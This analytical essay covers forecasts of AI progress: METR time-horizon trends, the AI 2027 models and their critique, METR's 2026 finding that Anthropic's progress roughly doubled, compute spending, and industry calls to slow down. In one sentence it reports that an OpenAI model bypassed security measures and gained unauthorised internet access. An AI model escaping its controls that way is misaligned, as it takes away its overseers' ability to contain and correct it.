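1. They started from the 80% time horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, about 15 minutes.
2. They estimated how long a horizon a superhuman coder would need.
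3. They estimated the current doubling time and whether it would stay the same. They gave substantial weight to a version in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before.
4. They shortened the remaining time further, because AI would speed up AI research along the way.

They were unsure about each of these values, so they ran the calculation many times, each time drawing the values at random from ranges, to get a spread of dates.

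The third step makes growth faster than exponential. If the first doubling takes T months and each later one takes 10% less, then n doublings take

T × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / 0.1 months.

As n grows, 0.9ⁿ shrinks towards zero, so the total never exceeds 10 × T. The horizon therefore becomes infinite on a fixed date. The table shows the effect on a forecast that starts in March 2025 with a doubling time of 4.5 months, which is between METR's original figures for models since 2023 and since 2024. The table leaves out the speed-up from AI research.

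| Required horizon | Doublings from 15 minutes | Steady doubling | Each doubling 10% faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| One working month (167 hours) | 9.4 | September 2028 | July 2027 |
| One working year (2,000 hours) | 13.0 | January 2030 | December 2027 |
| Ten working years | 16.3 | April 2031 | March 2028 |
| No limit | infinite | never | December 2028 |

Raising the requirement from a month to ten years delays the date by two and a half years if every doubling takes the same time, but by less than nine months if each doubling takes less time than the last.

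The fourth step brings the date forward again. If half of all progress comes from better algorithms, and AI doubles the speed of that half, the overall pace rises 1.5-fold and a year's progress takes eight months. This may count the same effect twice, because AI's help with research is also one reason to expect doublings to get shorter.

### titotal's criticism and the revised model

In June 2025 a physicist who blogs as titotal published a long critique of these models. His main objection was that the assumed curve largely determined the results, and the arithmetic above supports this. If Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon had been 15 seconds instead of 15 minutes, the date for year-long tasks would be more than two years later with steady doubling, in March 2032, but only five months later with shrinking doublings, in May 2028. Since a 60-fold change in the starting measurement barely changes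 the second forecast, that forecast is not really an extrapolation of the measurement.

The initial doubling time still matters a great deal. If it is seven months, the date for year-long tasks moves from December 2027 to July 2029.

titotal also argued that the curve fitted the past poorly. Followed backwards from a 4.5-month doubling, it implies that the previous ten doublings took seven years and that the earliest of them took 13 months. METR had measured a steady seven months, which gives just under six years for ten doublings. He also found mismatches between the published description of the models and their code.

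Lifland accepted some of the errors and revised the model, which moved its dates later. He defended the shape of the curve, arguing that an AI able to do any task a person can do has an infinite horizon, which a steady exponential never reaches. He also thought that going from one-year to two-year tasks probably takes fewer new skills than going from one-day to two-day tasks. Both arguments are reasons to expect doubling times to shorten eventually, but they don't establish when the shortening starts or whether the rate should be 10%.

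Later measurements have not settled whether the doubling time is shrinking or steady. The 80% horizon rose from 15 minutes to about four hours by spring 2026, which is four doublings in roughly 14 months. The accelerating curve in the table gives 3.5 doublings over that period and the steady one gives 3.1. Progress was faster than either, but a steady doubling time of three and a half months would fit just as well, and the uncertainty in the recent horizons is larger than these differences.

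At the end of 2025 the group released the AI Futures Model, a new simulation of how automated coding, research judgement and computing power for experiments combine to drive progress. Its dates for fully automated coding were several years later than the April forecast's, mostly because the group now expected AI to speed up research less before that point.

In early 2026, Kokotajlo and Lifland graded the scenario's predictions for 2025. Most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule, but the quantities they could measure had advanced at about 65% of the predicted pace. In the scenario, the superhuman coder arrives 23 months after publication. At 65% of that pace, it would arrive after about 35 months, in March 2028.

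By August 2026 Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, gave a 50% chance that a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) would exist before 2029. A SAR is an AI that a company would rather keep than its entire human research staff, which makes it a more demanding milestone than a superhuman coder. Less than three months later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) reported in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now thought a SAR would probably arrive during 2027. The biggest reason was METR's assessment of Anthropic.

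### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR published the assessment on 5 November 2026. Its staff had spent eleven weeks examining internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. They also held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though it could use Anthropic's models for free.

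The main published measurement uses the AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI. Scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* quotes METR as saying this means the past year brought as much benchmark progress as the two years before it. Based on all its evidence, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

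The estimate depends partly on unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic finished training three of them between July and October. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic had put the acceleration at 1.7x in the documentation for its Haiku 5.5 model, and that METR got a higher figure by including newer unreleased models.

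METR then asked what had caused the acceleration. It was confident that training compute had not started growing faster. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, though it called this very uncertain and thought other causes had mattered a good deal in late 2025. The timing offers some support for this guess, since Rodriguez points out that the break came at about the time Claude became able to write code on its own for hours.

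Staff at Anthropic credited AI with far larger effects, estimating in informal polls that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, double what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence because people gave them with little thought and individual productivity is not the same as company-wide progress. AI mostly assisted researchers and could not yet independently make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training.

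Readers cannot check most of the argument. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement by Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defending the decision. He accepted that it made METR's work harder to check, but said that publishing what drives the speed-up would give other developers a roadmap. He added that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, though it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up research.

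The difference between 1.9 and 2 matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at a doubling of the rate of progress, if AI automation plausibly caused it. In August the company reported less than a twofold acceleration. Rodriguez writes that METR calculated 1.97 from the company's private data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. According to Rodriguez, Anthropic has since stated in a filing for its stock market listing that it has crossed the threshold. The benchmark data alone, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8, could not have shown whether it had.

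### Other explanations for the speed-up

Claude Mythos may have caused a one-time jump in ability. The philosopher Toby Ord notes that it came from a much bigger training run than earlier models, and that bigger runs usually bring a single gain. Allowing for this, he finds that progress has been about 1.4 times as fast as before. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart and found that a jump at Mythos plus a slope 1.63 times the earlier one also fit the data quite well.

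The recent trend on that chart is 29 points a year, so the earlier rate was about 15. If the underlying rate is now 1.4 times the earlier one, it is about 21 points a year, and the Mythos jump supplied the other eight points of the past year's gain. A forecaster who extends the full 29 points a year expects another 58 points in two years, while one who treats the Mythos jump as a one-time gain expects 43.

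Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replies that the test scores were never METR's main reason for its conclusion, only the part of the evidence that Anthropic allowed it to publish. METR says the unpublished evidence made it take the doubling more seriously. That is a good reason to give its judgement some weight, but the public data support "faster" much better than "twice as fast". Bot Mutiny reports that METR's own estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how it did the analysis.

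Another possibility is that Anthropic was catching up. When METR included models from all developers, using a different calculation from Ord's, the acceleration fell to 1.4x. METR thought Anthropic's earlier scores might have understated its models' abilities, or that rivals might have tuned their models more closely to the benchmarks.

nostalgebraist (2024), in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread that has run since 2024, offers a more specific explanation. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. The frontier as a whole therefore sped up once, and two companies reached the new pace at different times. If reinforcement learning on a large scale explains OpenAI's break, it could explain Anthropic's too, and nobody attributed the 2024 break to AI agents, which were not good enough then.

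This explanation accounts well for the drop from 1.9x to 1.4x. It also implies a different future, because a company that adopts a better training method moves to a faster pace and stays there, while a company whose AI speeds up its own research should keep accelerating. But METR had access to data on reinforcement learning and still attributed most of the present acceleration to AI. The economist Karthik Tadepalli also tested the result on public data, expecting to cast doubt on it, and was convinced.

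Rising inputs are harder to rule out. Training compute kept growing at its old rate, so it can explain continued progress but not the acceleration. Anthropic could also have hired more researchers, collected more data or run more experiments. Rodriguez argues that a hiring spree or a single breakthrough might have started the acceleration but could not have sustained it. That is true of a one-time increase, but not of an input that grows faster year after year. The public version of the assessment doesn't include the figures needed to calculate how much Anthropic's spending on experiments contributed.

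All of these estimates also rely on tasks that are easy to grade. METR listed this as a reason it might be overstating the acceleration, and added that Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. The estimates could also understate the acceleration. Rodriguez notes that growth in mathematics scores has not sped up much, even as AI has begun to solve problems that mathematicians had worked on for decades.

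### What doubled progress implies about researchers

If AI has doubled the overall pace, it must have sped up researchers by much more. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works this out in three steps. She did not take part in METR's assessment or see its full version.

Let s be the share of progress that came from better algorithms, rather than from more training compute, before the acceleration, and a the factor by which algorithmic progress has sped up. If compute grows as before, overall progress speeds up by

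(1 − s) + s × a.

For this to equal 2, a must be 3 if algorithms accounted for half of progress and 2.5 if they accounted for two thirds. Cotra gets the same range of 2.5 to 3, then widens it to between 2 and 3 because the size and cause of the acceleration are uncertain.

Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labour and experiments matter equally, so algorithmic progress rises with the square root of labour. Making progress 2 to 3 times as fast therefore takes 4 to 9 times as much labour.

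Finally, faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the researchers need more and more help to maintain the new pace. Cotra estimates that after several months, labour would have to be sped up perhaps 10-fold. She means that everyone at the company would think, type and talk ten times as fast, which would help far more than having ten times as many employees.

This is close to the 12-fold increase that Anthropic's staff reported, but the match is weak confirmation. If the true acceleration is Ord's 1.4x, the same formulas require only about a threefold speed-up of labour, before allowing for ideas becoming harder to find. The polls would then be too high by a factor of about four, which is quite possible. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, from April 2026, judged it very unlikely that Anthropic's AI was as useful as having every employee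 work four hours in each hour.

Cotra's last step also changes how to interpret future data. If the AECI keeps rising by 29 points a year through 2027, the cause could be a one-time change in training methods, or increasing help from AI that only just makes up for new ideas becoming harder to find. Growth well above 29 points a year would be better evidence that the acceleration is self-reinforcing.

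She says that if it does, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Rodriguez describes the pattern: two years of progress in one year, then in six months, then in three months, then in six weeks. After the first year, the remaining steps take

6 + 3 + 1.5 + … = 12 months.

This is the same kind of series as the one titotal criticised, except that each step is 50% shorter than the last instead of 10%, so the total time is finite whatever level of ability counts as superintelligence. METR saw no sign of a bottleneck that would prevent further progress in the next 12 months, but its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times and it was not confident in the conclusion. Progress could also continue without each step taking half as long as the last.

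### The update of 10 November 2026

Lifland and colleagues converted METR's findings into an AI-attributable acceleration of 1.7x. Taking 80% of the measured gain gives about the same number:

1 + 0.8 × (1.9 − 1) ≈ 1.7.

On their reading, reality was five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. This also contradicted their own model, since an acceleration of at least 1.7x by November 2026 had less than a 4% chance even in Kokotajlo's version, the most aggressive. On Ord's reading, there would be no such surprise, because AI could account for at most the full 1.4x.

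To get new dates, they kept the AI Futures Model unchanged and filtered its results. Each run of the model starts with different assumptions, for example about how quickly AI's research judgement improves, and produces its own history of AI progress. They discarded every run that did not match METR's figure for November 2026. The median date for a SAR in the remaining runs was February 2027.

With 10,000 runs, fewer than 400 would have reached 1.7x by November. Those runs combine several fast assumptions, so they stay fast afterward. When runs also had to show an acceleration of 1.2x in May 2026, the dates moved later, because a run that meets both conditions is usually growing more slowly than one that only has to reach 1.7x in November.

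Filtering treats the acceleration as known, but METR's estimate is very uncertain. Suppose, with invented numbers, that METR would report a figure this high 80% of the time if the true acceleration were at least 1.7x, and 10% of the time if it were lower. Starting from the model's 4%, the probability that the acceleration is really that large becomes

(0.04 × 0.8) / (0.04 × 0.8 + 0.96 × 0.1) = 25%.

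Filtering in effect sets it to 100%. But the model's 4% may have been wrong. The group suspected it was and looked for faults in the model, without reaching strong conclusions.

There is also direct evidence against the filtered runs. In the median filtered run, AI already had the research taste of a median human researcher by September 2026, meaning it was as good at choosing which experiments to run and what to conclude from them. But AI agents showed poor judgement in both METR's evaluation-design task and the Princeton-based team's research projects. Anthropic's unreleased models may be better, but the published evidence suggests that AI lags most in taste.

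Lifland and colleagues did not rely on the filtered model alone. They also made several simpler extrapolations:

| What they extended | Date for a SAR |
|---|---|
| Research taste, in a straight line at the recent rate of progress | July or September 2027 |
| Staff reports of how much AI speeds up their work, exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| Share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
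| Gain in research speed per ECI point, if staff reports are accurate | December 2027 |
| The same, if AI automated almost nothing a year ago | July 2027 |
| Tom Davidson's simple model of AI improving its own software | Sometime in 2027 |

The two dates for research taste depend on whether the calculation includes uncertainty about its parameters. Davidson's model assumes that better software can keep progress accelerating without more computing power.

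The dates in the table agree well, but they are not independent, because most of them are based on METR's assessment or on Anthropic's own data about the same twelve months. If Anthropic's staff overrate their productivity, for instance, at least two rows would change.

The forecast date also depends on the assumed shape of the curve. Anthropic reported that the share of its AI research that Claude leads, under human supervision, rose from less than 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. If the share started at 1% and grows linearly, it reaches 95% around the end of 2027. If it follows a logistic curve through the same two points, it reaches 95% by March 2027. A company whose AI leads 95% of research tasks might still need people for the remaining 5%, so a SAR would not necessarily arrive on either date.

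The group's final forecasts also drew on judgement. Its members expected a SAR in 2027, and they put the chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028 at between 35% and 65%. Both forecasts assume no substantial deliberate slowdown, though the group called for an industry-wide pause in the same post.

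## Whether AI companies sustain or slow their own trends

Forecasts for 2027 usually assume that AI companies will keep raising their spending and won't deliberately slow down. Both are choices, made by people who look at the same charts as the forecasters. In the chip industry, shared expectations helped keep Moore's Law going, and from 1992 a roadmap listed what suppliers would have to deliver and when. AI companies have no such document, though scaling laws, long-term orders and capability charts each provide some of the same guidance.

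### Scaling laws and long-term orders

Scaling laws resemble Dennard's rules, which let chip planners work out what a smaller transistor would require. Once OpenAI and DeepMind had published scaling laws, any developer could estimate how much ten times the compute would lower a model's error, and could expect its rivals to make the same estimate. But scaling laws don't predict when a developer will have that compute, which depends on how much it spends.

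Orders for computing capacity have dates. Anthropic disclosed some of its orders on 26 October 2026 in its S-1, the filing a US company makes before selling shares to the public. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* lists two of the largest. Anthropic will spend at least $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036 and up to $120.5 billion with SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, by 2029. The SpaceXAI contracts will cost about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is available, which Anthropic expects in December.

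Anthropic redacted the total of its computing commitments, which run until 2045. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* cites two outside figures that count different things. Reuters reported at least $518 billion over a decade, about 80% of which Anthropic can't cancel or must pay whether or not it uses the capacity. MarketWatch's estimate of up to $807 billion includes spending that may not happen.

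These contracts are more binding than the chip roadmap, which nobody had to follow. A data-centre builder whose customer must pay can borrow money and order chips without guessing whether there will be demand. But the contracts do much less to coordinate suppliers, because each one commits a single buyer to a quantity of computing, whereas the roadmap gave every supplier requirements for the same year. The contracts also don't oblige Anthropic to train larger models, because it can move chips between training and serving customers.

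### METR's chart and investment

METR started in 2023 to give the public and policymakers independent evidence about the pace of AI. The Indian Express reports that METR's researchers had not expected the results on their time-horizon chart to fall on such a straight line. Companies began to compete for the longest horizon, and investors began to study the chart for signs that the AI boom was fading or speeding up.

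The newspaper also claims that companies have spent hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres and chips, hoping to continue the chart's rise, and that it may be only a slight exaggeration to say the chart is supporting the global stock market. However, it names no company or investor that changed a spending decision because of the chart. It quotes the Stanford researcher Rishi Bommasani calling METR's evaluations "hugely influential", but he is referring to the audience they reached.

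The boom began before METR published the chart in March 2025. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft had already spent about $250 billion on capital projects in 2024, according to figures in *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). Not all of that was for AI. The chart may have helped keep the boom going, but its effect would be hard to separate from that of the revenue growth investors saw over the same period.

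There is better evidence that companies spend because they expect more capable models, whichever trend chart they use. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) calculates that at least 66% of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to training, research and internal use. Most of that money pays off only if the next models are better. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the filing to mean that Anthropic's core plan is to have AI improve AI, and that the company will lose to its rivals if the plan fails.

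### Capital spending and the feedback behind it

Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent over $210 billion on capital projects in the third quarter of 2026, according to Fitzgerald, 84% more than a year earlier. They plan to spend $720 billion to $740 billion over the full year. Epoch AI estimates that a dollar buys 1.49 times as much AI computing each year, so if all this spending went on AI chips, the computing power bought would grow by a factor of

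1.84 × 1.49 ≈ 2.7 a year.

This is close to the 2.5-fold growth that Epoch AI found in the computing power of chips sold. Measured in doublings, higher spending accounts for about 60% of the growth.

AI companies' spending can sustain itself as long as it produces results. Companies expect better models, so they order computing capacity a year or more ahead. When it arrives, they train those models and serve more customers, and the revenue and test results justify the next order.

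This has worked for Anthropic so far. Its revenue rose from $1.16 billion in the first half of 2025 to $16.29 billion in the first half of 2026. It earned $2.08 in revenue per dollar spent on compute in the second quarter of 2026, up from $0.40 in early 2025. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic links this rise to buying capacity 12 to 18 months ahead. Demand then outgrew what it had ordered.

Until recently, the four large companies could pay for their expansion out of their own earnings. The Turkish report *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım* shows that they no longer can. The last column of the table extends the report's figures by one year at the same growth rates.

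| First nine months of the year | 2025 | 2026 | 2027, if growth continues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital spending | $257 billion | $497 billion | $959 billion |
| Cash from operations | $402 billion | $498 billion | $617 billion |
| Left over | $144 billion | $1 billion | −$341 billion |

To stay on this trend, the companies would have to raise about $340 billion from outside or draw down their reserves. They have started to borrow heavily. LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026) reports that the four and Oracle issued $218 billion of bonds in the first nine months of 2026. It also cites a Bank of America estimate that the largest data-centre companies could spend up to $1,163 billion in 2027. Even that upper figure is only about 60% more than the four plan to spend in 2026, compared with growth of 84% in the past year, and the growth would be slower still if the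 estimate covers more companies. Some newer entrants plan to grow faster, such as SpaceX, which expects to spend $278 billion in 2027, up from $88 billion in 2026, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*.

### What would interrupt the spending

Anthropic's revenue could fall short of its compute costs. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) points out that the company's compute commitments are fixed while its customers can leave at any time. Its five largest compute deals will cost an estimated $103 billion a year on average once suppliers have delivered the capacity. Revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, equivalent to $67 billion a year. At that quarter's growth rate of 45%, revenue would pass $103 billion a year within about four months. At 10% a quarter, it would take more than a year,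 and Anthropic has other costs to cover.

Investors could also refuse to fund the expansion even before revenue disappoints. Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026) describes how the four companies lost $900 billion of market value in one day in late October, after Google, Meta and Amazon reported spending more cash than they had taken in. Google's cloud revenue had just doubled, so weak demand for AI computing was not obviously the problem. But growth in its search advertising had slowed, and investors had begun to compare the cost of capital with the return on it.

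Late deliveries can slow the trend even when buyers have the money. Microsoft cut its 2026 spending plan by $5 billion because outside suppliers were behind schedule. Getting power could also cause delays. In June the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which oversees US electricity markets, ordered six regional grid operators to justify or reform their rules for connecting data centres.

A loss of confidence would slow compute growth only after a delay. Companies order capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, so if they placed no new orders after the end of 2026, deliveries would continue until about mid-2028, and Anthropic would still have to pay for most of its share. A compute forecast for 2027 is therefore much more reliable than one for 2029.

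### Calls for a slower pace

Some of the people who depend on this growth now want to be able to slow it. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Jared Kaplan, who had worked on OpenAI's scaling laws. The letter asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI research. It did not ask any company to slow down yet, and it warned that competition puts each company under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

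On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further and proposed a three-step plan. Companies would give independent evaluators roughly the same access as employees, democratic governments and industry would together govern the pace of AI, and the United States would seek coordination with China. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Anthropic committed only to the first step, which lets outsiders see what the company is doing but does not slow it down.

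US President Donald Trump rejected a slowdown, arguing that it would give China an advantage (TRT Haber, *Nvidia CEO'su Huang, yapay zekayı olabildiğince "hızlı" geliştirme çağrısı yaptı*). Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, also rejected one. He told CBS News that development should go "as fast as we can", though he said companies should never release unsafe products (*Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang calls for AI to be developed*). Weeks earlier, he had said that AI companies should pace themselves if they felt out of control (Dina, 2026, *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*). Nvidia sells most of its chips to the companies that would be slowing down, so Huang has a business interest in opposing a slowdown.

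Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September, together with Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes the accord's commitments as voluntary. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed at a meeting on 3 December to hire external auditors by the end of that month and to have minimum internal controls by the end of January. They also aim for a board committee that checks compliance to hold its first meeting by the end of January. None of this limits how fast the companies develop AI, which may be why Nvidia could sign the accord.

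### The pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic

In September, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models after one of them bypassed security measures and gained unauthorised access to the internet, as Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* describes the pause as coming "at a real competitive cost" but does not quantify it.

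On 30 November, Anthropic announced that it was delaying the pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights (the parameters a thief would need to copy it). *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling this "very substantial" in a race where US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Smaller-scale research continued and will make up for some of the delay, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (UA.News, 2026). Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model in research to make later models more capable. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects stopping AI development but wants a law that sets speed limits, including a wait of 60 to 90 days for every frontier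 developer.

The AI Futures Project estimated how these measures would change its own forecasts. The table gives the median delays from Lifland (2026), *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*.

| Measure | Status | Median delay |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training starts six weeks late | Announced by Anthropic | 2–3 days to dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day wait, kept up as AI takes over research | Anthropic is trying it as an experiment | 2 weeks to a SAR, 4 weeks to AI that automates nearly all white-collar work |
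| 60–90-day wait from January 2027 | Proposed as law | About 2 months to a SAR, 3.5–5 months to AI that automates nearly all white-collar work |

The late start causes so little delay because it happens once and other research continues. A waiting period applies to each new model and slows the use of that model to build its successor. Lifland thinks the first estimate is slightly too low. All three estimates come from a model in which AI greatly speeds up research. If METR has overestimated that effect, the waiting periods would delay progress less, since developers would lose less by not using their newest model.

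Measurements of the trend could not confirm any of this. Even if all AI progress stopped for six weeks, time horizons that double every 3.6 months would be only 23% shorter than the trend predicts, which is well within METR's margin of error for a single model.

Outsiders can't verify the delay directly either. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day training starts. In its October filing, the company had also told investors about a delay of more than a month, and it released new models on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading. These are fair reasons to doubt that the delay hurt Anthropic much. But the newsletter accepts that the company delayed something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

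No law has followed. Eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026) noted that there were no new rules and no real enforcement. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", since large companies can absorb the fixed costs of compliance and the makers of small custom models cannot. The objection is stronger against auditing every model than against the waiting period, which Amodei would apply only to significantly more capable frontier models.

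### Rivals without a shared timetable

Flamm attributed the steady pace of chip improvement to each company expecting its competitors to keep going, and AI companies find it hard to slow down for the same reason. Chipmakers could see one another's technical assumptions in the roadmap, but OpenAI complains that it makes safety decisions without knowing whether other companies follow comparable standards.

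OpenAI has started to publish its progress in perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next word, so that companies have a common scale for setting limits. The scale would be AI's closest equivalent to the feature sizes in the chip roadmap, but it would mark where developers must stop and prove that their safeguards work. Companies would first have to agree on which text to test. The scale would also miss much of what post-training adds, and OpenAI proposes using it alongside other tests.

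Without an agreement, one company can't slow the trend for long by holding back. If the leader stopped, a rival a few months behind would soon reach the same point. Amodei says Chinese models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months behind the American frontier. Even if every US company stopped, then, the best available models would be delayed by about that long, or 1.7 to 3.3 doublings of METR's time horizon at the recent rate. The delay would be longer if Chinese developers progress partly by learning from American models.

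Chipmakers ignored the slower pace planned in their 1999 roadmap. AI companies have a reason for restraint that chipmakers lacked, because they believe their own products could become dangerous. Several are asking for rules that would also bind their competitors. But so far they have slowed down only on their own terms and for weeks at a time, while data centres for larger models are still being built.

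## From "if the trend continues" to a probability: how forecasts were made and scored

The forecast "month-long tasks by spring 2027 if the trend continues" leaves out futures in which investors stop paying, a law slows developers, or training methods stop improving. To give a probability, a forecaster has to include those futures and estimate how likely each one is.

### Weighting the possible courses

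Divide the future into possible courses of the trend, exactly one of which will happen. Writing P for probability,

P(event by a date) = sum over all courses of P(course) × P(event by that date, given that course).

A conditional forecast gives only one of the second factors. The example below uses invented probabilities and the dates for month-long tasks at 50% success on METR's tests.

| Course of the trend | Probability | Month-long tasks arrive |
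|---|---|---|
| The fast trend holds | 45% | Spring 2027 |
| It slows to the older rate | 35% | Spring 2028 |
| It stalls | 20% | Not before 2030 |

By mid-2027, month-long tasks have arrived only if the fast trend held, so the probability is

0.45 × 1 + 0.35 × 0 + 0.20 × 0 = 45%.

The probability is 80% by mid-2028. It reaches 50% in spring 2028, which makes that the median date. The median is a year later than the "trend continues" date because continuation, though the most likely of the three courses, is less likely than the two slower ones combined.

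The second factors are rarely exactly 0 or 1, because even a date only a year away is typically off by about ten months. Suppose the probability of month-long tasks by mid-2027 is 60% on the fast course and 15% on the slower one. The total falls to

0.45 × 0.60 + 0.35 × 0.15 ≈ 32%.

A common way to score probabilities like these is to square the difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who says 45% scores 0.30 if the event happens and 0.20 if it doesn't, while one who treats the trend as certain scores 0 if it happens and 1 if it doesn't. If the true chance is 45%, their expected scores are 0.25 and 0.55, so ignoring the other possible courses gives a worse score on average, even though it sometimes gives a perfect one.

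### Adding a speed-up and doubts about the measure

AI might also speed up its own development enough to do month-long tasks even before spring 2027. Suppose the probability of this is 10%. If we take those ten percentage points from the fast course, the total by spring 2027 is still 45% and the median stays in spring 2028. If we take them from the slower course, the total rises to 55% and the median moves a year earlier, to spring 2027.

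The jump is so large because each course in the example has a single date. With a spread of dates, the median would move more smoothly, but two people whose probabilities differ by only a few points could still report quite different medians. After METR's report on Anthropic, Lifland moved his median for a Superhuman AI Researcher from about 2030 to 2027. Zvi Mowshowitz put the probability of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 under 50%, "but not so far under". The two forecasts may differ by only a few points, even though 2027 is likely under Lifland's and not under Mowshowitz's. Mowshowitz also worried that some people had begun to treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome instead of one possibility.

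The example so far concerns METR's test tasks. For real work, the forecaster needs a second set of probabilities. She might give a 50% chance that AI can do month-long real projects as soon as it can do month-long test tasks. She might give a 30% chance that real work lags by five doublings, which is close to the gaps Naam found and takes 18 months at the fast rate. In the remaining 20%, the gap widens so much that AI can't do month-long real projects before 2030.

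| By | On METR's tasks | In real work |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2027 | 45% | 0.45 × 0.5 = 22.5% |
| Mid-2028 | 80% | 0.80 × 0.5 = 40% |
| End of 2028 | 80% | 40% + 0.45 × 0.3 = 53.5% |

The median for real work is autumn 2028, a year and a half after the date in the original conditional forecast. This calculation treats the gap as independent of the trend's speed. If the fast growth comes mostly from training on tasks that a computer can grade, the gap will tend to be wider when the trend is faster, and the chance of real month-long projects by mid-2027 is below 22.5%.

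### Asking people for conditional probabilities

METR's *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (2025) attempts to measure such second factors. Experts and superforecasters, people with outstanding records at predicting world events, estimated how various test results would change the probability they gave to a threefold acceleration of AI progress. Both groups agreed that better-than-human scores on RE-Bench, a set of day-long AI research tasks, would barely change their estimates. Many already expected AI to reach the top of that test by 2027, so their estimates should already have reflected that result. Success on open-ended, month-long research projects would change their estimates more.

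A conditional forecast can't be tested if its condition isn't met, and a prediction market then has to refund its customers. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, markets have been slow to offer such questions partly for this reason. AI forecasting systems now match or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, but AI did significantly worse on conditional questions when the Forecasting Research Institute tested it about a year earlier.

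A conditional probability also differs from a causal one. If time horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, that probably means investors kept paying and governments did not intervene. The probability of automated research given that trend reflects the funding and the lack of intervention as well as the trend itself. It is the right number for the weighting formula, but it doesn't measure how much a government would delay automated research by slowing the trend.

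### How forecasters did on AI tests

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) asked 169 superforecasters and experts in various fields to forecast risks to humanity and the developments that might lead to them. By the time FRI published *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers. The table shows the average probability that each group assigned to what AI then achieved. The first three rows cover tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading.

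| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25.0% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal result at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad | 8.6% | 2.3% |

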